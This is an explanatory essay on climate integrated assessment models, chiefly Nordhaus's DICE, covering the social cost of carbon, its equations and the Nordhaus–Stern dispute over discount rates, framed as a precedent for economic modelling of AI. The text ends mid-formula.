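# Climate integrated assessment models and their critics: a precedent for modelling AI

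## What are climate integrated assessment models, and what is the social cost of carbon?

A climate integrated assessment model (IAM) is a computer model that combines a description of the economy with a description of the climate. In the model, economic activity releases carbon dioxide, which warms the planet, and the warming reduces economic output. Economists began building these models around 1990 to work out how much it is worth paying now to avoid harm decades from now.

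Cutting emissions costs money now, and much of the benefit goes to people not yet born. William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, built the best known of the models, DICE (the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), around the idea that cutting emissions is an investment like any other. *Integrated Assessment Models of Climate Change* (Nordhaus, 2017) treats the climate as a kind of capital, like machines and education. A society that spends part of its output on cutting emissions consumes less today but can consume more later because it avoids some damage.

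Left alone, markets will make too little of this investment because carbon dioxide is an externality, a cost that falls on people other than whoever caused it. The owner of a coal plant pays for the coal and the wages, but the warming from the plant's emissions spreads over the whole world. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2018) explains in its background paper on Nordhaus's work that one firm's emissions have a negligible effect on its own productivity. Metcalf and Stock, in *The Role of Integrated Assessment Models in Climate Policy*, call greenhouse gases "a textbook case of a global externality". The usual remedy is to make each polluter pay a price equal to the damage done, as the British economist A. C. Pigou argued in the 1920s. Setting that price requires an estimate of the damage.

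The social cost of carbon (SCC) is an estimate of the present value, in dollars, of all future harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. An SCC of $50 would mean that it is worth paying up to $50 today to keep one ton out of the air. The harm from an extra ton, and therefore the SCC, depends on the path that the economy and the climate are already following. A government can use the SCC to set a carbon tax, and US regulators have used it to value the benefits of rules on vehicles, buildings and power plants.

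The social cost of carbon can be stated per ton of carbon or per ton of carbon dioxide, and the two are easy to confuse. A carbon atom has a weight of 12 and a molecule of carbon dioxide a weight of 44, so a ton of carbon makes about 3.67 tons of carbon dioxide when it burns. A price of $10 per ton of carbon dioxide is therefore the same as $36.67 per ton of carbon, as the MIT economist Robert Pindyck (2013) explains in *Climate Change Policy*. Pindyck uses dollars per ton of carbon dioxide, while Fernández-Villaverde, Gillingham and Scheidegger (2024), in *Climate Change through the Lens of Macroeconomic Modeling*, write their formula for the optimal tax in dollars per ton of carbon.

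Estimates of the SCC vary widely. Pindyck describes a debate over values from about $10 to $200 per ton of carbon dioxide. Mastrandrea's *Calculating the Benefits of Climate Policy* cites a survey by the economist Richard Tol of 211 estimates, which ranged from slightly below zero (an extra ton would do a little good) to several hundred dollars or more. Differences in units explain little of this spread, which comes from the parts of the models and from what each modeller puts into them.

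### The six elements of a model

Pindyck considers the models close to useless as guides to policy, but he describes their structure clearly. He identifies six elements in most economic analyses of climate policy. A modeller either calculates each element within the model or supplies it as an input.

1. Future emissions of greenhouse gases, both with no new policy and under one or more plans to cut them. These rest on forecasts of economic growth and of carbon intensity, the amount of gas that the economy releases per dollar of output.
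2. The concentration of those gases in the air, given past, present and future emissions. Oceans, soils and plants take up part of what people emit.
3. The rise in temperature that follows from the higher concentration, globally or by region, and sometimes changes in rainfall, storms and sea level too.
4. The economic impact of the warming, usually as lost output and consumption. Modellers convert deaths and social or political harm into money and add them to the loss. The equation that does this work is the damage function.
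5. The cost of abatement, that is, of cutting emissions by various amounts now and later, which requires a guess about future technology.
6. Social welfare: assumptions about how to weigh the consumption that people give up for abatement today against the consumption that their descendants gain.

In a full IAM, the fourth element feeds back into the first, because an economy damaged by warming produces less and so emits less. This loop keeps the forecasts consistent with one another but, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes, does not make them accurate. The links between elements vary widely in quality. In *Q&A*, an explainer for the website Carbon Brief, Evans and Hausfather (2018) point out that climate scientists can rely on physical laws that do not change, but no such laws exist for how fuels are bought and sold or how diets shift as incomes rise. Pindyck calls the economic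 impact the most speculative element.

The climate half of an IAM has to be simpler than the large simulations that climate scientists run, for a reason the Academy sets out. People act on what they expect. A firm deciding whether to build a plant today considers fuel prices and taxes decades ahead, and those depend on what everyone else decides. The modeller therefore has to find a path on which people's choices today are consistent with the future those choices produce, and each added variable makes that path much harder to find. Air does not act on expectations, so a physical model can calculate each moment from the one before and can include an enormous number of variables.

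Nordhaus reduced the carbon cycle and the climate to a handful of nearly linear equations, simple enough to include in an economic model. DICE has 12 behavioural equations and, in its simplest form, about 240 lines of working code. A 1,000-year run takes five seconds.

Simplifying the climate science introduced errors. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues describe a 2021 test in which Simon Dietz and others compared the climate modules of economic models with current climate science. Most of the modules greatly overstated the delay between an emission and the warming it causes. This error pushes the harm further into the future, where it counts for less, so the models' estimate of the best carbon price is too low. The 2023 version of DICE has a new climate module that addresses this problem.

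### Two families under one name

Everything so far describes cost-benefit IAMs, the small models that express climate damage in money and weigh it against the cost of cutting emissions. The three most important for the SCC are DICE, PAGE (Policy Analysis of the Greenhouse Effect) and FUND (the Climate Framework for Uncertainty, Negotiation and Distribution). Because these models put a monetary value on both climate damage and emissions cuts, they can produce an SCC and an "optimal" amount of warming.

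Process-based IAMs describe energy and land use in detail, down to particular fuels and technologies. Nordhaus says the largest IAMs have as many as half a million variables. Examples of process-based IAMs include IMAGE, GCAM, REMIND and MESSAGE-GLOBIOM (Wilson, Guivarch and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating process-based integrated assessment models of climate change mitigation*). A modeller typically gives such a model a target, such as a limit of 2°C, and solves for a cheap way to meet it. With few exceptions, these models leave out the damage climate change does to the economy, so they can show what a target would cost and which technologies would meet it, but not whether it is worth the money.

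The names vary by author. Weyant (2017), in *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change*, calls the second family "detailed process" models, while Evans and Hausfather refer to simple and complex ones. The modellers' association, the Integrated Assessment Modelling Consortium (IAMC), acknowledges "some confusion about what IAMs are" in the literature. The IAMC wiki's *The common Integrated Assessment Model (IAM) documentation* does little to clear this up for readers who come from the SCC debate, because the 18 fully documented models it lists do not include DICE, PAGE or FUND.

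The confusion matters because people can easily quote a criticism of one family against the other. Pindyck writes of "IAMs" without qualification, though his examples are DICE, PAGE and FUND. His charge that modellers simply made up their damage functions does not apply to a model without one. Criticisms of process-based models can likewise be misapplied to DICE. Wilson and colleagues cite critics who see technological hubris in process-based models and say they leave out the social forces that drive technical change, but these criticisms concern a level of detail that DICE never attempted.

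The two families of models need different kinds of checking. A process-based model is so intricate that outsiders struggle to see how it arrives at a result. A cost-benefit model can fit in a spreadsheet, where anyone can follow the steps, so critics argue about whether its assumptions are defensible. Critics of both families complain that the results look more certain than they are.

### Discounting, climate sensitivity and uncertainty

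A discount rate is the yearly rate at which economists mark down future gains and losses to compare them with present ones. A harm of $1,000 a century away counts as about $8 today at a rate of 5 percent and about $85 at 2.5 percent. Nordhaus reports that lowering the rate from 5 to 2.5 percent raised DICE's estimate of the SCC for 2020 from $22 to $133 per ton of carbon dioxide. A modeller can infer the rate from how people save and invest, or choose it on ethical grounds, and the two methods can give different rates.

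Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. It is hard to estimate because warming changes other processes that in turn increase or reduce the warming. Modest uncertainty about the strength of these feedbacks can lead to large uncertainty about the final temperature. Mastrandrea found that the late-2000s versions of the three cost-benefit models used similar central values for climate sensitivity but represented the uncertainty differently. DICE used a single figure of 3°C, FUND used a distribution with a mean of 2.85°C, and PAGE used a distribution from 1.5°C to 5°C.

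When a model's inputs are distributions instead of single figures, its users can run a Monte Carlo simulation. They run the model many times, drawing inputs at random from the distributions each time, and obtain a distribution of results. Nordhaus describes such an exercise with DICE that varied five inputs, including climate sensitivity, the damage function and productivity growth. The average SCC was about 15 percent higher than the figure from best guesses alone, a small change compared with the effect of the discount rate.

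That 15 percent covers only uncertainty about the numbers in the equations. Structural uncertainty means not knowing the right equations or probability distributions, and more random draws do not reduce it. For example, DICE subtracts the harm from warming from each year's output. Pindyck thinks it more likely that warming slows growth, so that losses build up from year to year, and he cites a study of 136 countries by Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken in which higher temperatures slowed growth. If a model includes only the first kind of effect, running it more times will not capture the second.

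A model can match the past well and still have the wrong equations. Wilson and colleagues note that quite different versions of a model can produce the same output, and that two errors in one model may partly cancel out.

### Origins

Both families grew out of the energy models of the 1970s, which economists used to project demand for fuels and the technologies that would supply it. Nordhaus's first climate model, published in 1975 and 1977, was one of these. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, it tracked carbon through seven reservoirs, from the upper atmosphere to the deep ocean, and calculated the cheapest way to keep carbon dioxide in the air below a ceiling. It had no damage function because nobody had yet added up what climate change would cost, and Nordhaus warned at the time that it could not show how much climate change to allow. By today's labels, it is closer to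 the process-based models than to DICE.

The change came in papers published between 1991 and 1993. "To Slow or Not to Slow" (1991) had the cost-benefit question in its title, a paper in *Science* followed in 1992, and "Rolling the 'DICE'" came out in 1993. Sources disagree on when DICE first appeared. The American research institute EPRI dates it to 1992, and the Academy to the book that Nordhaus published in 1994. Unlike the model of the 1970s, DICE included an explicit damage function inside a model of long-run growth. In 1996 Nordhaus and Zili Yang added a version with separate regions, RICE. Nordhaus made both available in ordinary software, including Excel, so that other researchers could run and alter them. This openness partly explains why DICE became the usual starting point for rivals and critics.

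In 2018 Nordhaus received the Nobel prize in economics "for integrating climate change into long-run macroeconomic analysis". He shared it with Paul Romer, who had shown how markets generate new technology. *Integrating nature and knowledge into economics* (2018), the Nobel Prize's account of the award for general readers, acknowledges under the heading "Huge uncertainties" that Nordhaus's models cannot remove the uncertainty about the climate or the damage from climate change. It says the models can still be used to show how the right price for carbon changes under different assumptions.

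People who model artificial intelligence look to this history because they have a similar shortage of evidence. Nordhaus observes that studies of climate damage generally stop at 3°C of warming, and Pindyck points out that no data describe what happens to an economy over the 20 or 50 years after a rise of 5°C. An economist who wants to estimate the effects of AI that could do most human work, or the chance that it ends in catastrophe, has much the same problem. The available data come from the early, mild part of the change, so the modeller has to choose an equation to extrapolate to the outcomes that matter most.

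## How does DICE turn a ton of carbon dioxide into a price?

DICE traces a ton of carbon dioxide through a chain of equations, from the production that released it to the consumption people lose because of it. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) sets out the equations and results of the 2023 version. The earlier working paper of the same title (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023) gives most of the parameter values within the equations. The model treats the world as one economy that makes a single good, and runs from 2020 in five-year steps.

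### Output, emissions and the cost of cutting them

World output, after climate losses and the cost of cutting emissions, is

Q = (1 − Λ) × (1 − Ω) × A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is the stock of capital, L is population (also used as the workforce) and A is productivity. The exponents mean that 1 percent more capital yields about 0.3 percent more output. Ω is the share of output lost to climate damage, and Λ is the share spent on abatement. The modellers fix the paths of population and productivity in advance. Population rises from 7.75 billion towards 10.8 billion, in line with UN projections. Since warming cannot change either path, it slows growth in DICE only by leaving people less output to invest.

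Carbon dioxide emissions depend on output:

E = (σ × Y + land-use emissions) × (1 − μ)

Y is output before the two deductions. σ is carbon intensity, which starts at 0.291 tons per $1,000 of output. Without climate policy, it at first falls by 1.5 percent a year. μ is the control rate, the share of emissions that policy removes, which Barrage and Nordhaus put at about 5 percent today. The same rate applies to methane and the other gases that people can cut.

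The cost of abatement, as a share of output, is

Λ = θ × μ^2.6

In 2020 θ is 0.109, so eliminating all emissions at once would cost 10.9 percent of world output. Halving them would cost only 1.8 percent, because the cheapest cuts are made first. By 2100 the cost of eliminating all emissions falls to 2.7 percent of output. Barrage and Nordhaus set θ from the price of a "backstop", a technology or mix of technologies that could replace all fossil fuels. They estimate that price at $515 per ton in 2050, using results from process-based models, so DICE depends partly on these larger models.

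This equation also links the control rate to a carbon price. Firms that must pay for each ton cut emissions until avoiding the next ton costs as much as paying for it. In DICE, these costs are equal when the carbon price is the backstop price times μ^1.6. A cut of 39 percent in 2050 therefore needs a price of $515 × 0.39^1.6, or about $114. Barrage and Nordhaus report $115 for a path with that control rate.

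### Carbon, temperature and damage

Emissions enter four reservoirs, whose contents add up to the extra carbon in the air. The reservoirs are a mathematical device and do not correspond to real places. For each one, the change in its contents R over a period is

ΔR = ξ × E − R / (α × τ)

ξ is the fraction of emissions that enters the reservoir, and τ sets how slowly carbon leaves it. The term α is new in the 2023 version. It rises as the land and oceans take up carbon and as the planet warms, so that carbon leaves the air more slowly. Earlier versions had no such term, although oceans and soils absorb a smaller share of emissions when emissions are large. Barrage and Nordhaus cite a comparison of detailed carbon models in which 30 percent of a release of 100 billion tons of carbon was still in the air after a century, against 70 percent of a release of 5,000 billion tons. Their new equations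 follow the historical record closely but do badly on the very large release.

Carbon in the air traps heat. The extra heat, called radiative forcing and measured in watts per square metre, is

F = 3.93 × log₂(M / M₁₇₆₅) + forcing from other gases

M is the carbon in the air and M₁₇₆₅ is its pre-industrial level. Each doubling of M adds 3.93 watts per square metre, which warms the surface by 3 °C in the long run. About 1.7 °C of that warming comes through a fast component with a time lag of four years, and the other 1.3 °C through a slow component, representing the deep ocean, with a lag of 236 years.

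Damage depends on the temperature rise T alone:

Ω = 0.003467 × T²

The loss is 1.4 percent of output at 2 °C of warming, 3.1 percent at 3 °C and 7.0 percent at 4.5 °C. For the 3.6 °C that the model projects for 2100 under current policies, the equation gives a loss of 4.5 percent, close to the 4.4 percent that Barrage and Nordhaus report. The evidence for the coefficient is thin, and they warn against using the equation above 4 °C. The loss depends only on the current temperature, not on how fast the planet warmed or how long it has been warm.

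### The planner and the price

What remains is to decide how much of each period's output to consume, how much to invest in capital and how much to spend on abatement. Nordhaus gives the decision to an imaginary planner who acts for the whole world and maximises

W = Σ Π(t) × L(t) × c(t)^(1 − η) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, sets how fast an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. With η at 1.5, the value in the working paper, an extra dollar is worth about 35 percent as much to someone with twice the consumption. The discount factor Π reduces the weight on later periods, partly through pure time preference (δ), which marks down future welfare only because it comes later. (Barrage and Nordhaus write ρ and φ for δ and η.) Economists have long disputed how to choose δ and η.

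The social cost of carbon comes from the same sum. It is the welfare lost through one more ton of emissions, divided by the welfare gained through one more dollar of consumption in the same year:

SCC(t) = − (∂W / ∂E(t)) / (∂W / ∂C(t))

C is total consumption. Suppose that an extra ton lowers W by 50 units and an extra dollar raises it by 1 unit. An extra ton and an extra $50 together would leave people as well off as before, so the SCC is $50. The division converts welfare, which has no natural unit, into money. The model doesn't have to be run again with an extra ton, because the software that finds the best path also calculates how much W would change if one unit were added to or subtracted from each equation. The SCC is the ratio of two of those numbers.

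A planner free to set emissions will cut them until avoiding one more ton would cost as much as the harm it prevents. The SCC on that path is also the best carbon tax. On any other path, the SCC still measures the harm from one more ton, but a government that taxed carbon at that rate would change the path, and with it the harm per ton.

### One ton, worked by hand

A short calculation comes close to the model's answer. A common central estimate is that every 1,000 billion tons of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45 °C, so one ton warms it by 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ °C. DICE's own parameters give a similar figure. A thousand billion tons of carbon dioxide contain 273 billion tons of carbon. If 30 percent of that carbon is still in the air after a century, it adds 82 billion tons to the roughly 850 billion there in 2015. With a climate sensitivity of 3 °C, the eventual warming is 3 × log₂(932/850),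 or about 0.40 °C.

The damage equation converts that warming into a dollar loss. When T is 2 °C, a small further rise costs 2 × 0.003467 × 2, or about 1.4 percent of output per degree. With world output at $150 trillion a year, that is $2.08 trillion a year per degree. A single ton causes 4.5 × 10⁻¹³ °C of warming, so the loss from it is about $0.94 a year.

The loss grows with the economy. If it grows at 2 percent a year forever, its present value is $0.94 divided by the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. The ton therefore costs $31 at a discount rate of 5 percent, where the gap is 3 percentage points, and $94 at a discount rate of 3 percent, where the gap is 1 point. Barrage and Nordhaus also ran the full model at constant discount rates.

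| Discount rate | By hand | DICE-2023, SCC for 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $31 | $32 |
| 4% | $47 | $49 |
| 3% | $94 | $87 |
| 2% | no finite value | $176 |

The match is partly luck. The arithmetic makes the answer too high by assuming that all of the warming arrives at once and by starting from 2 °C, which the world has not yet reached. It makes the answer too low by then holding the temperature at 2 °C forever. In the model's current-policy run, warming reaches 3.6 °C by 2100, when the same small rise costs 80 percent more as a share of output. The arithmetic also leaves out the investment that people give up when damage makes them poorer. It assumes that the economy grows at 2 percent forever, so the sum has no limit once the discount rate falls to 2 percent, whereas growth in DICE slows down.

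The example also shows that most of the harm can be far in the future. Losses more than a century ahead account for only about a twentieth of the $31 at a 5 percent discount rate, but more than a third of the $94 at 3 percent. An economist who uses the lower rate relies heavily on what DICE projects for the world after 2120.

### What DICE-2023 recommends

Barrage and Nordhaus compare a future in which today's weak policies continue with several futures under stricter policies. In the "cost-benefit optimal" run, the planner chooses policy freely from 2025. In the "Paris" run, countries meet their 2030 pledges and then tighten their policies slowly. The social cost of carbon (SCC) is in 2019 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide.

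| | Current policies | Paris, extended | Cost-benefit optimal | 2 °C limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming in 2100 | 3.6 °C | about 3 °C | 2.6 °C | 2 °C |
| Emissions cut in 2050 | 10% | 27% | 39% | 55% |
| Output lost to damage in 2100 | 4.4% | 3.1% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| SCC for 2020 | $66 | $61 | $50 | $75 |
| Gain over current policies (present value) | – | $85 trillion | $120 trillion | $107 trillion |

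The SCC is lower on the optimal path than under current policies because an extra ton does less harm in a cooler world. It is higher under the 2 °C limit because the limit works like a damage function that rises sharply at 2 °C, so the planner must offset each extra ton with expensive cuts.

The bottom row shows that holding warming to 2 °C, rather than the 2.6 °C sometimes quoted as the warming that economics recommends, gives up about $12 trillion out of a total of some $6,660 trillion, or 0.2 percent. Barrage and Nordhaus describe the planner's objective as flat near its maximum. Because the two paths are so close in value, modest changes to the inputs can reverse their ranking. The 2 °C target passes the cost-benefit test at a discount rate of 2 percent, and also with an alternative damage function that puts the loss at 9 percent of output for 3 °C of warming. That damage function alone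 raises the SCC to $124.

All the runs assume that every country takes part and charges the same carbon price, which Barrage and Nordhaus call highly optimistic. Real policy would cost more for the same cut in emissions. They also found that, in the model, warming stays within 1.5 °C only if emissions fall implausibly fast or a depression cuts output by about 75 percent.

Other recent models agree with DICE when they use the same discount rate. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* reports a mean of $185 per ton from GIVE, a newer model built separately, at a near-term rate of 2 percent. DICE-2023 gives $176 at a constant 2 percent. The two teams' preferred figures, $185 for GIVE and $66 for DICE, differ mainly because Barrage and Nordhaus use a rate that starts at 4.5 percent and declines over time. But GIVE's range, from $44 to $413, is much wider than the gap between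 the two models at 2 percent.

### How the answer has moved since 1992

Nobody can test DICE against data in the usual statistical way, because most of its projections are for the far future. In *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming*, Nordhaus (2018) instead examined how much his own model had changed. He took the 1992 code, which still ran, and replaced its parts one at a time with those of the 2016 version, recording the results after each step.

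The SCC for 2015 rose from $4.54 to $30.98 per ton, both in 2010 dollars. The first versions of DICE did not report an SCC, so Nordhaus calculated the $4.54 figure later. The new carbon cycle raised the SCC by 66 percent, the new damage function by 59 percent, the new utility function by 47 percent and a higher figure for current output by 36 percent. Faster productivity growth raised it by 15 percent, and a revised carbon intensity lowered it by 9 percent. These effects multiply, and together with some smaller ones they raise the SCC nearly sevenfold.

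Nordhaus concludes that the major revisions came from the economics, although the largest single step came from the carbon cycle. Grouping the steps supports him, since the changes to damage, utility, output and productivity together multiply the SCC by about 3.7, and all the changes to the carbon cycle and climate multiply it by about 1.8. Still, 1.8 is not a small factor for the supposedly settled half of the model. The 47 percent from the utility function also differs in kind from the other steps, because the new values for δ and η reflect a changed view of how to weigh the future.

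The 1992 model projected the 2015 concentration of carbon dioxide in the air accurately, but this seems to be because two errors cancelled. It projected 399 parts per million, close to the actual figure of about 400, even though it overestimated that year's industrial emissions at 42.3 billion tons against 35.7 billion. The new carbon cycle later raised the SCC, which is consistent with the old one removing carbon from the air too quickly.

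Projected world output in 2100 changed more than any other input, rising from $218 trillion to $816 trillion. Some of the increase came from a better way of comparing prices between countries, but most came from dropping the belief, common among forecasters in the 1980s, that productivity growth would fall sharply after 2025. Higher output raises the SCC because a richer world emits more and has more to lose from warming. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) added an AI sector to DICE-2023 and assumed that AI would bring growth on the scale of an industrial revolution, with income per person growing at 4.1 percent a year in 2100 instead of 1.8. This raised the SCC for 2050 under current policies from $166 to $425.

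Nordhaus is somewhat reassured that most of the revisions are no larger than the model's own uncertainty estimates would suggest. For the 2016 version, he gives a range of $6 to $93 for the SCC (5th to 95th percentile). This is limited reassurance, because he calculated the range 25 years after the first model, whose implied SCC of $4.54 falls just below it. His comparison of DICE with other models shows more clearly that agreement between models, such as DICE and GIVE, can make an estimate look much more certain than it is. The range of different models' central projections for warming in 2100 was 0.6 to 2.1 °C wide, depending on the study, while a Monte Carlo simulation of DICE alone gave a range 3.2 °C wide.

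The SCC has kept rising. In *Revisiting the social cost of carbon*, Nordhaus expected the 2016 model's figure of $31 to grow by 3 percent a year, reaching about $36 by 2020. DICE-2023 gives $66 for that year under current policies, and inflation between 2010 and 2019 explains only a small part of the difference. Besides the new carbon cycle, the 2023 version has a larger damage coefficient and a discount rate that allows for the risks of climate investments. Barrage and Nordhaus say the coefficient almost doubled, but Nordhaus's review lists the 2016 damage as 2.1 percent of output at 3 °C, which implies an increase of about 50 percent. The warming that DICE recommends has fallen as the SCC has risen. Exploring Economics' *Climate economics and the DICE model* reports that the optimum in Nordhaus's 2018 Nobel lecture was about 4 °C by 2150.

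### The faulty climate block

Nordhaus's review could not reveal a problem with the old climate equations, because it compared DICE only with later versions of itself and with similar models. *The climate in climate economics* (Folini, Kübler and colleagues, 2022) compared the climate half of DICE-2016 with the large models that climate scientists run. When the planner chose the best policy, the temperatures in DICE-2016 fell outside the range of projections from CMIP5, an international project that runs many of those models on common scenarios. Folini and colleagues caution that one might be sceptical of policy advice from that version.

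The problem was the parameter values, not the structure of the equations. The equations track three stores of carbon (the air, the upper ocean and the deep ocean) and two temperatures, and Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues report that this structure can imitate the large models fairly well. Folini and her co-authors kept the equations, chose new parameters to match public benchmark data from climate science, and joined the result, which they call CDICE, to the unchanged economics of DICE-2016.

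The SCC hardly changed, but the recommended long-run temperature fell by almost one degree, and the SCC became much less sensitive to the discount rate. This suggests that the old errors had roughly cancelled out in the SCC but not in the recommended temperature. Checking DICE-2016 by its SCC alone would not have revealed them.

The change in sensitivity has to do with the older climate modules, which put too long a delay between emissions and warming. Cutting the discount rate from 5 to 2.5 percent raises the present value of a loss 10 years away by about 27 percent, but it more than triples the present value of a loss 50 years away. A model that delays the harm too long therefore exaggerates the effect of the discount rate. In the 2016 version, that cut raised the SCC for 2020 sixfold. In DICE-2023, which has new climate equations, a larger cut, from 5 to 2 percent, multiplies it by 5.5,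 from $32 to $176. Other parts of the model changed too, but the sensitivity moved in the direction that Folini and her co-authors found. The discount rate is still the most powerful single input in DICE, though some of its effect in the older versions came from errors in how they modelled the climate.

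## Why did Nordhaus and Stern reach opposite conclusions?

A public quarrel over the discount rate began in 2006. In 2005 Gordon Brown, then Britain's finance minister, had asked Nicholas Stern to review the economics of climate change. Stern had been chief economist of the World Bank and head of the UK Government Economic Service, and Ackerman noted in *Debating Climate Economics* (2007) that nothing in his career suggested he was a radical. Yet the Stern Review called for cuts in greenhouse gas emissions of about 3 percent a year, starting almost immediately. Most economists who had studied the question, including Nordhaus, favoured small cuts at first and larger ones later.

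According to Pindyck, Nordhaus's recommendations implied a social cost of carbon of about $20 or less per ton of carbon dioxide, and Stern's implied more than $200. Nordhaus used the DICE model and Stern used PAGE, but Pindyck thinks each would have come close to the other's answer with the other's inputs. In *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (2007), Nordhaus traced Stern's result to a near-zero rate of pure time preference combined with a particular utility function, both of which help to set the discount rate.

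### The Ramsey rule

The formula that connects them takes its name from the British mathematician Frank Ramsey. It follows from the welfare sum that the planner in DICE maximises, in which an extra dollar adds c^(−η) to the welfare of a person whose consumption is c. An extra dollar t years from now is worth less than one today for two reasons. Pure time preference shrinks it by a factor of 1 + δ for each year of waiting. And if consumption per person grows at a rate g, the person who receives the dollar is richer and gains less from it. Together these give

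value today of a dollar in year t = (1 + δ)^(−t) × (1 + g)^(−ηt)

For small rates, this is almost the same as discounting at a single yearly rate R, where

R = δ + ηg

The term δ discounts welfare itself and would remain even if nobody grew richer. The term ηg depends on a forecast of growth and on a judgement about how much less a dollar matters to a richer person. If people expected their descendants to be poorer, g would be negative and this term would add weight to future dollars.

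Nordhaus set δ at 1.5 percent and η at 2. With growth of 2 percent a year, R is 5.5 percent. Stern set δ at 0.1 percent and η at 1, and expected growth of 1.3 percent, which makes R 1.4 percent. The table shows what $1,000 of damage in 100 years is worth today at these two rates and at two in between.

| Discount rate | Value today |
|---|---|
| 5.5% (Nordhaus) | $5 |
| 3% | $52 |
| 2% | $138 |
| 1.4% (Stern) | $249 |

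Because Stern uses a lower discount rate, damage a century from now counts about fifty times as much for him as for Nordhaus. *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2007) uses 6 percent as a typical critic's discount rate and gets a factor of a hundred. Two economists could therefore agree on every physical consequence of a ton of carbon dioxide and still differ this much on the present value of the damage.

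Pure time preference accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two rates. If Nordhaus had adopted only Stern's δ, his rate would have been 4.1 percent and the $1,000 would have been worth $18. Lowering η to 1 as well would have brought the rate to 2.1 percent and the value to $125. The remaining 0.7 points come from Stern's lower growth forecast, which is not an ethical judgment.

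Growth has a second effect, because a richer world also has more to lose. Weitzman shows this by reducing the Review to one sum. Stern's policy costs about 1 percent of output now and, on Weitzman's reading, avoids damage of about 5 percent of output a century later. As in the one-ton example, the answer depends on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate. By the Ramsey rule,

R − g = δ + (η − 1)g

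When η is 1, the second term is zero and only δ remains, whatever the growth rate. Stern's future benefit is then worth 4.5 percent of output today, which easily justifies spending 1 percent. With a discount rate of 6 percent and growth of 2 percent, the benefit is worth only about 0.1 percent of output, which is less than the policy costs.

### Market returns or equal treatment

Nordhaus chose δ and η so that R would match market returns. The best argument for this is that money spent on abatement could be invested elsewhere. If capital earns 5.5 percent a year, $5 invested today becomes about $1,000 in a century. Someone who spends $249 on abatement to spare the future $1,000 of harm could instead have invested it and left the future more than $50,000. Using market rates also keeps economists from imposing their own morals on everyone else. Weitzman compares Stern to a philosopher-king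 and says Stern should at least have tried to infer δ from how people behave.

The investment argument works only if somebody actually invests the money and passes on the proceeds for a hundred years. It also uses people's saving decisions today as a guide to what they owe future people, who can't yet buy or sell anything. Pindyck reports that estimates of δ from financial and economic data fall between 2 and 5 percent, but he doubts that people's preferences over their own lifetimes should govern choices that reach beyond 50 years. Stern (2013), in *Ethics, Equity and the Economics of Climate Change*, blames errors in the discounting debate partly on economists who overlooked problems with market information.

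There is also no single market rate. By Weitzman's figures, US Treasury bills have returned about 1 percent a year after inflation and company shares about 7 percent. $1,000 received in a century is worth $370 today at the first rate and about $1 at the second, a wider gap than the one between Stern and Nordhaus. The Ramsey rule does not explain the difference between these returns. When Weitzman extends the rule to allow for uncertain growth, with ordinary parameter values, it predicts 5.9 percent for the safe asset and 6 percent for shares.

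The choice of return depends on whether a project's benefits rise and fall with the economy. A project that is useful mainly in good times helps people who are already rich, so economists discount it at the higher rate. Nordhaus had this argument in the 1990s with William Cline, an economist who reached conclusions like Stern's using a rate of 1.5 percent and cited Treasury bills in support. Expressing climate damage as a share of output favours Nordhaus's position, because the damage then automatically moves with the economy. Weitzman thinks modellers adopted this form largely by accident. Much of the harm will fall on farmland, coasts and wild places, whose fate has little to do with progress in computing or medicine. If the link between damage and the economy is only half as strong as in these models, he calculates a rate of 1.7 percent for a century ahead, close to Stern's. Someone who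 relies strictly on market evidence could therefore agree with either Nordhaus or Stern.

Stern's case rests on treating generations equally. At a δ of 1.5 percent, the welfare of someone living a century from now counts for 23 percent as much as that of an equally well-off person today. Being born later seems a poor reason to count for less. At Stern's δ of 0.1 percent, the later person counts for about 90 percent as much, and Stern justified even this small reduction by the chance that humanity will not survive. Dietz and Stern (2008), in *Why economic analysis supports strong action on climate change*, replied to critics that ethics cannot be left out of the calculation. In their view, some economists accept severe climate risks because the risks fall on future generations and a high discount rate makes them look insignificant.

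Pindyck doubts that economists have the authority to call discounting unethical. He imagines John, who saves for his future grandchildren's education, and Jane, who has the same income and spends it on sports cars and expensive wines. Many people would call John more ethical, but nothing in economics supports that judgment. Pindyck therefore leaves the choice of δ to policy makers and says it could be positive, zero or even negative.

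A more technical objection concerns saving. Weitzman considers a family that lives on indefinitely and earns a constant return r on its wealth, counting its future earnings as part of that wealth. The share of its income that it should save is

s = (r − δ) / (ηr)

With δ near zero and η at 1, a family should save close to 100 percent of its income whatever the return, and no real family does. The figure is less absurd than it sounds, because "income" here includes a return on earnings the family has not yet received, so it is not the saving rate in a country's accounts. But people would still have to save far more than they do. If capital earns 6 percent, Stern's values imply that consumption should grow at 5.9 percent a year, about three times the growth that his critics expect.

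The objection is to Stern's η. If δ is zero, so that generations are treated equally, and η is 3, the family saves a third of its income. With growth of 2 percent, the Ramsey rule then gives a discount rate of 6 percent. Treating generations equally therefore does not require a low discount rate. It may even require a higher one, because η also measures aversion to inequality. Someone who cares a great deal about inequality and expects future people to be richer should hesitate to ask today's poorer generation to pay on their behalf. Stern's low η is therefore in tension with his egalitarian choice of δ. Pindyck puts the reasonable range for η at about 1 to 3 if it stands for aversion to inequality between generations, which places Stern's choice at the bottom.

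### Why uncertainty pushes the rate down

Weitzman shows that a government unsure whether Stern or his critics have the right discount rate should average the present values the rates produce, rather than the rates themselves. Suppose that 6 percent and 1.4 percent are equally likely to be correct. Under continuous compounding, $1,000 in a century is worth about $2.50 today at the first rate and $247 at the second, so its expected present value is about $125. The single rate that gives $125 is about 2 percent, far below the average of 3.7 percent.

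The general formula, where pᵢ is the probability that rate rᵢ is correct, is

r(t) = − ln(Σ pᵢ × e^(−rᵢt)) / t

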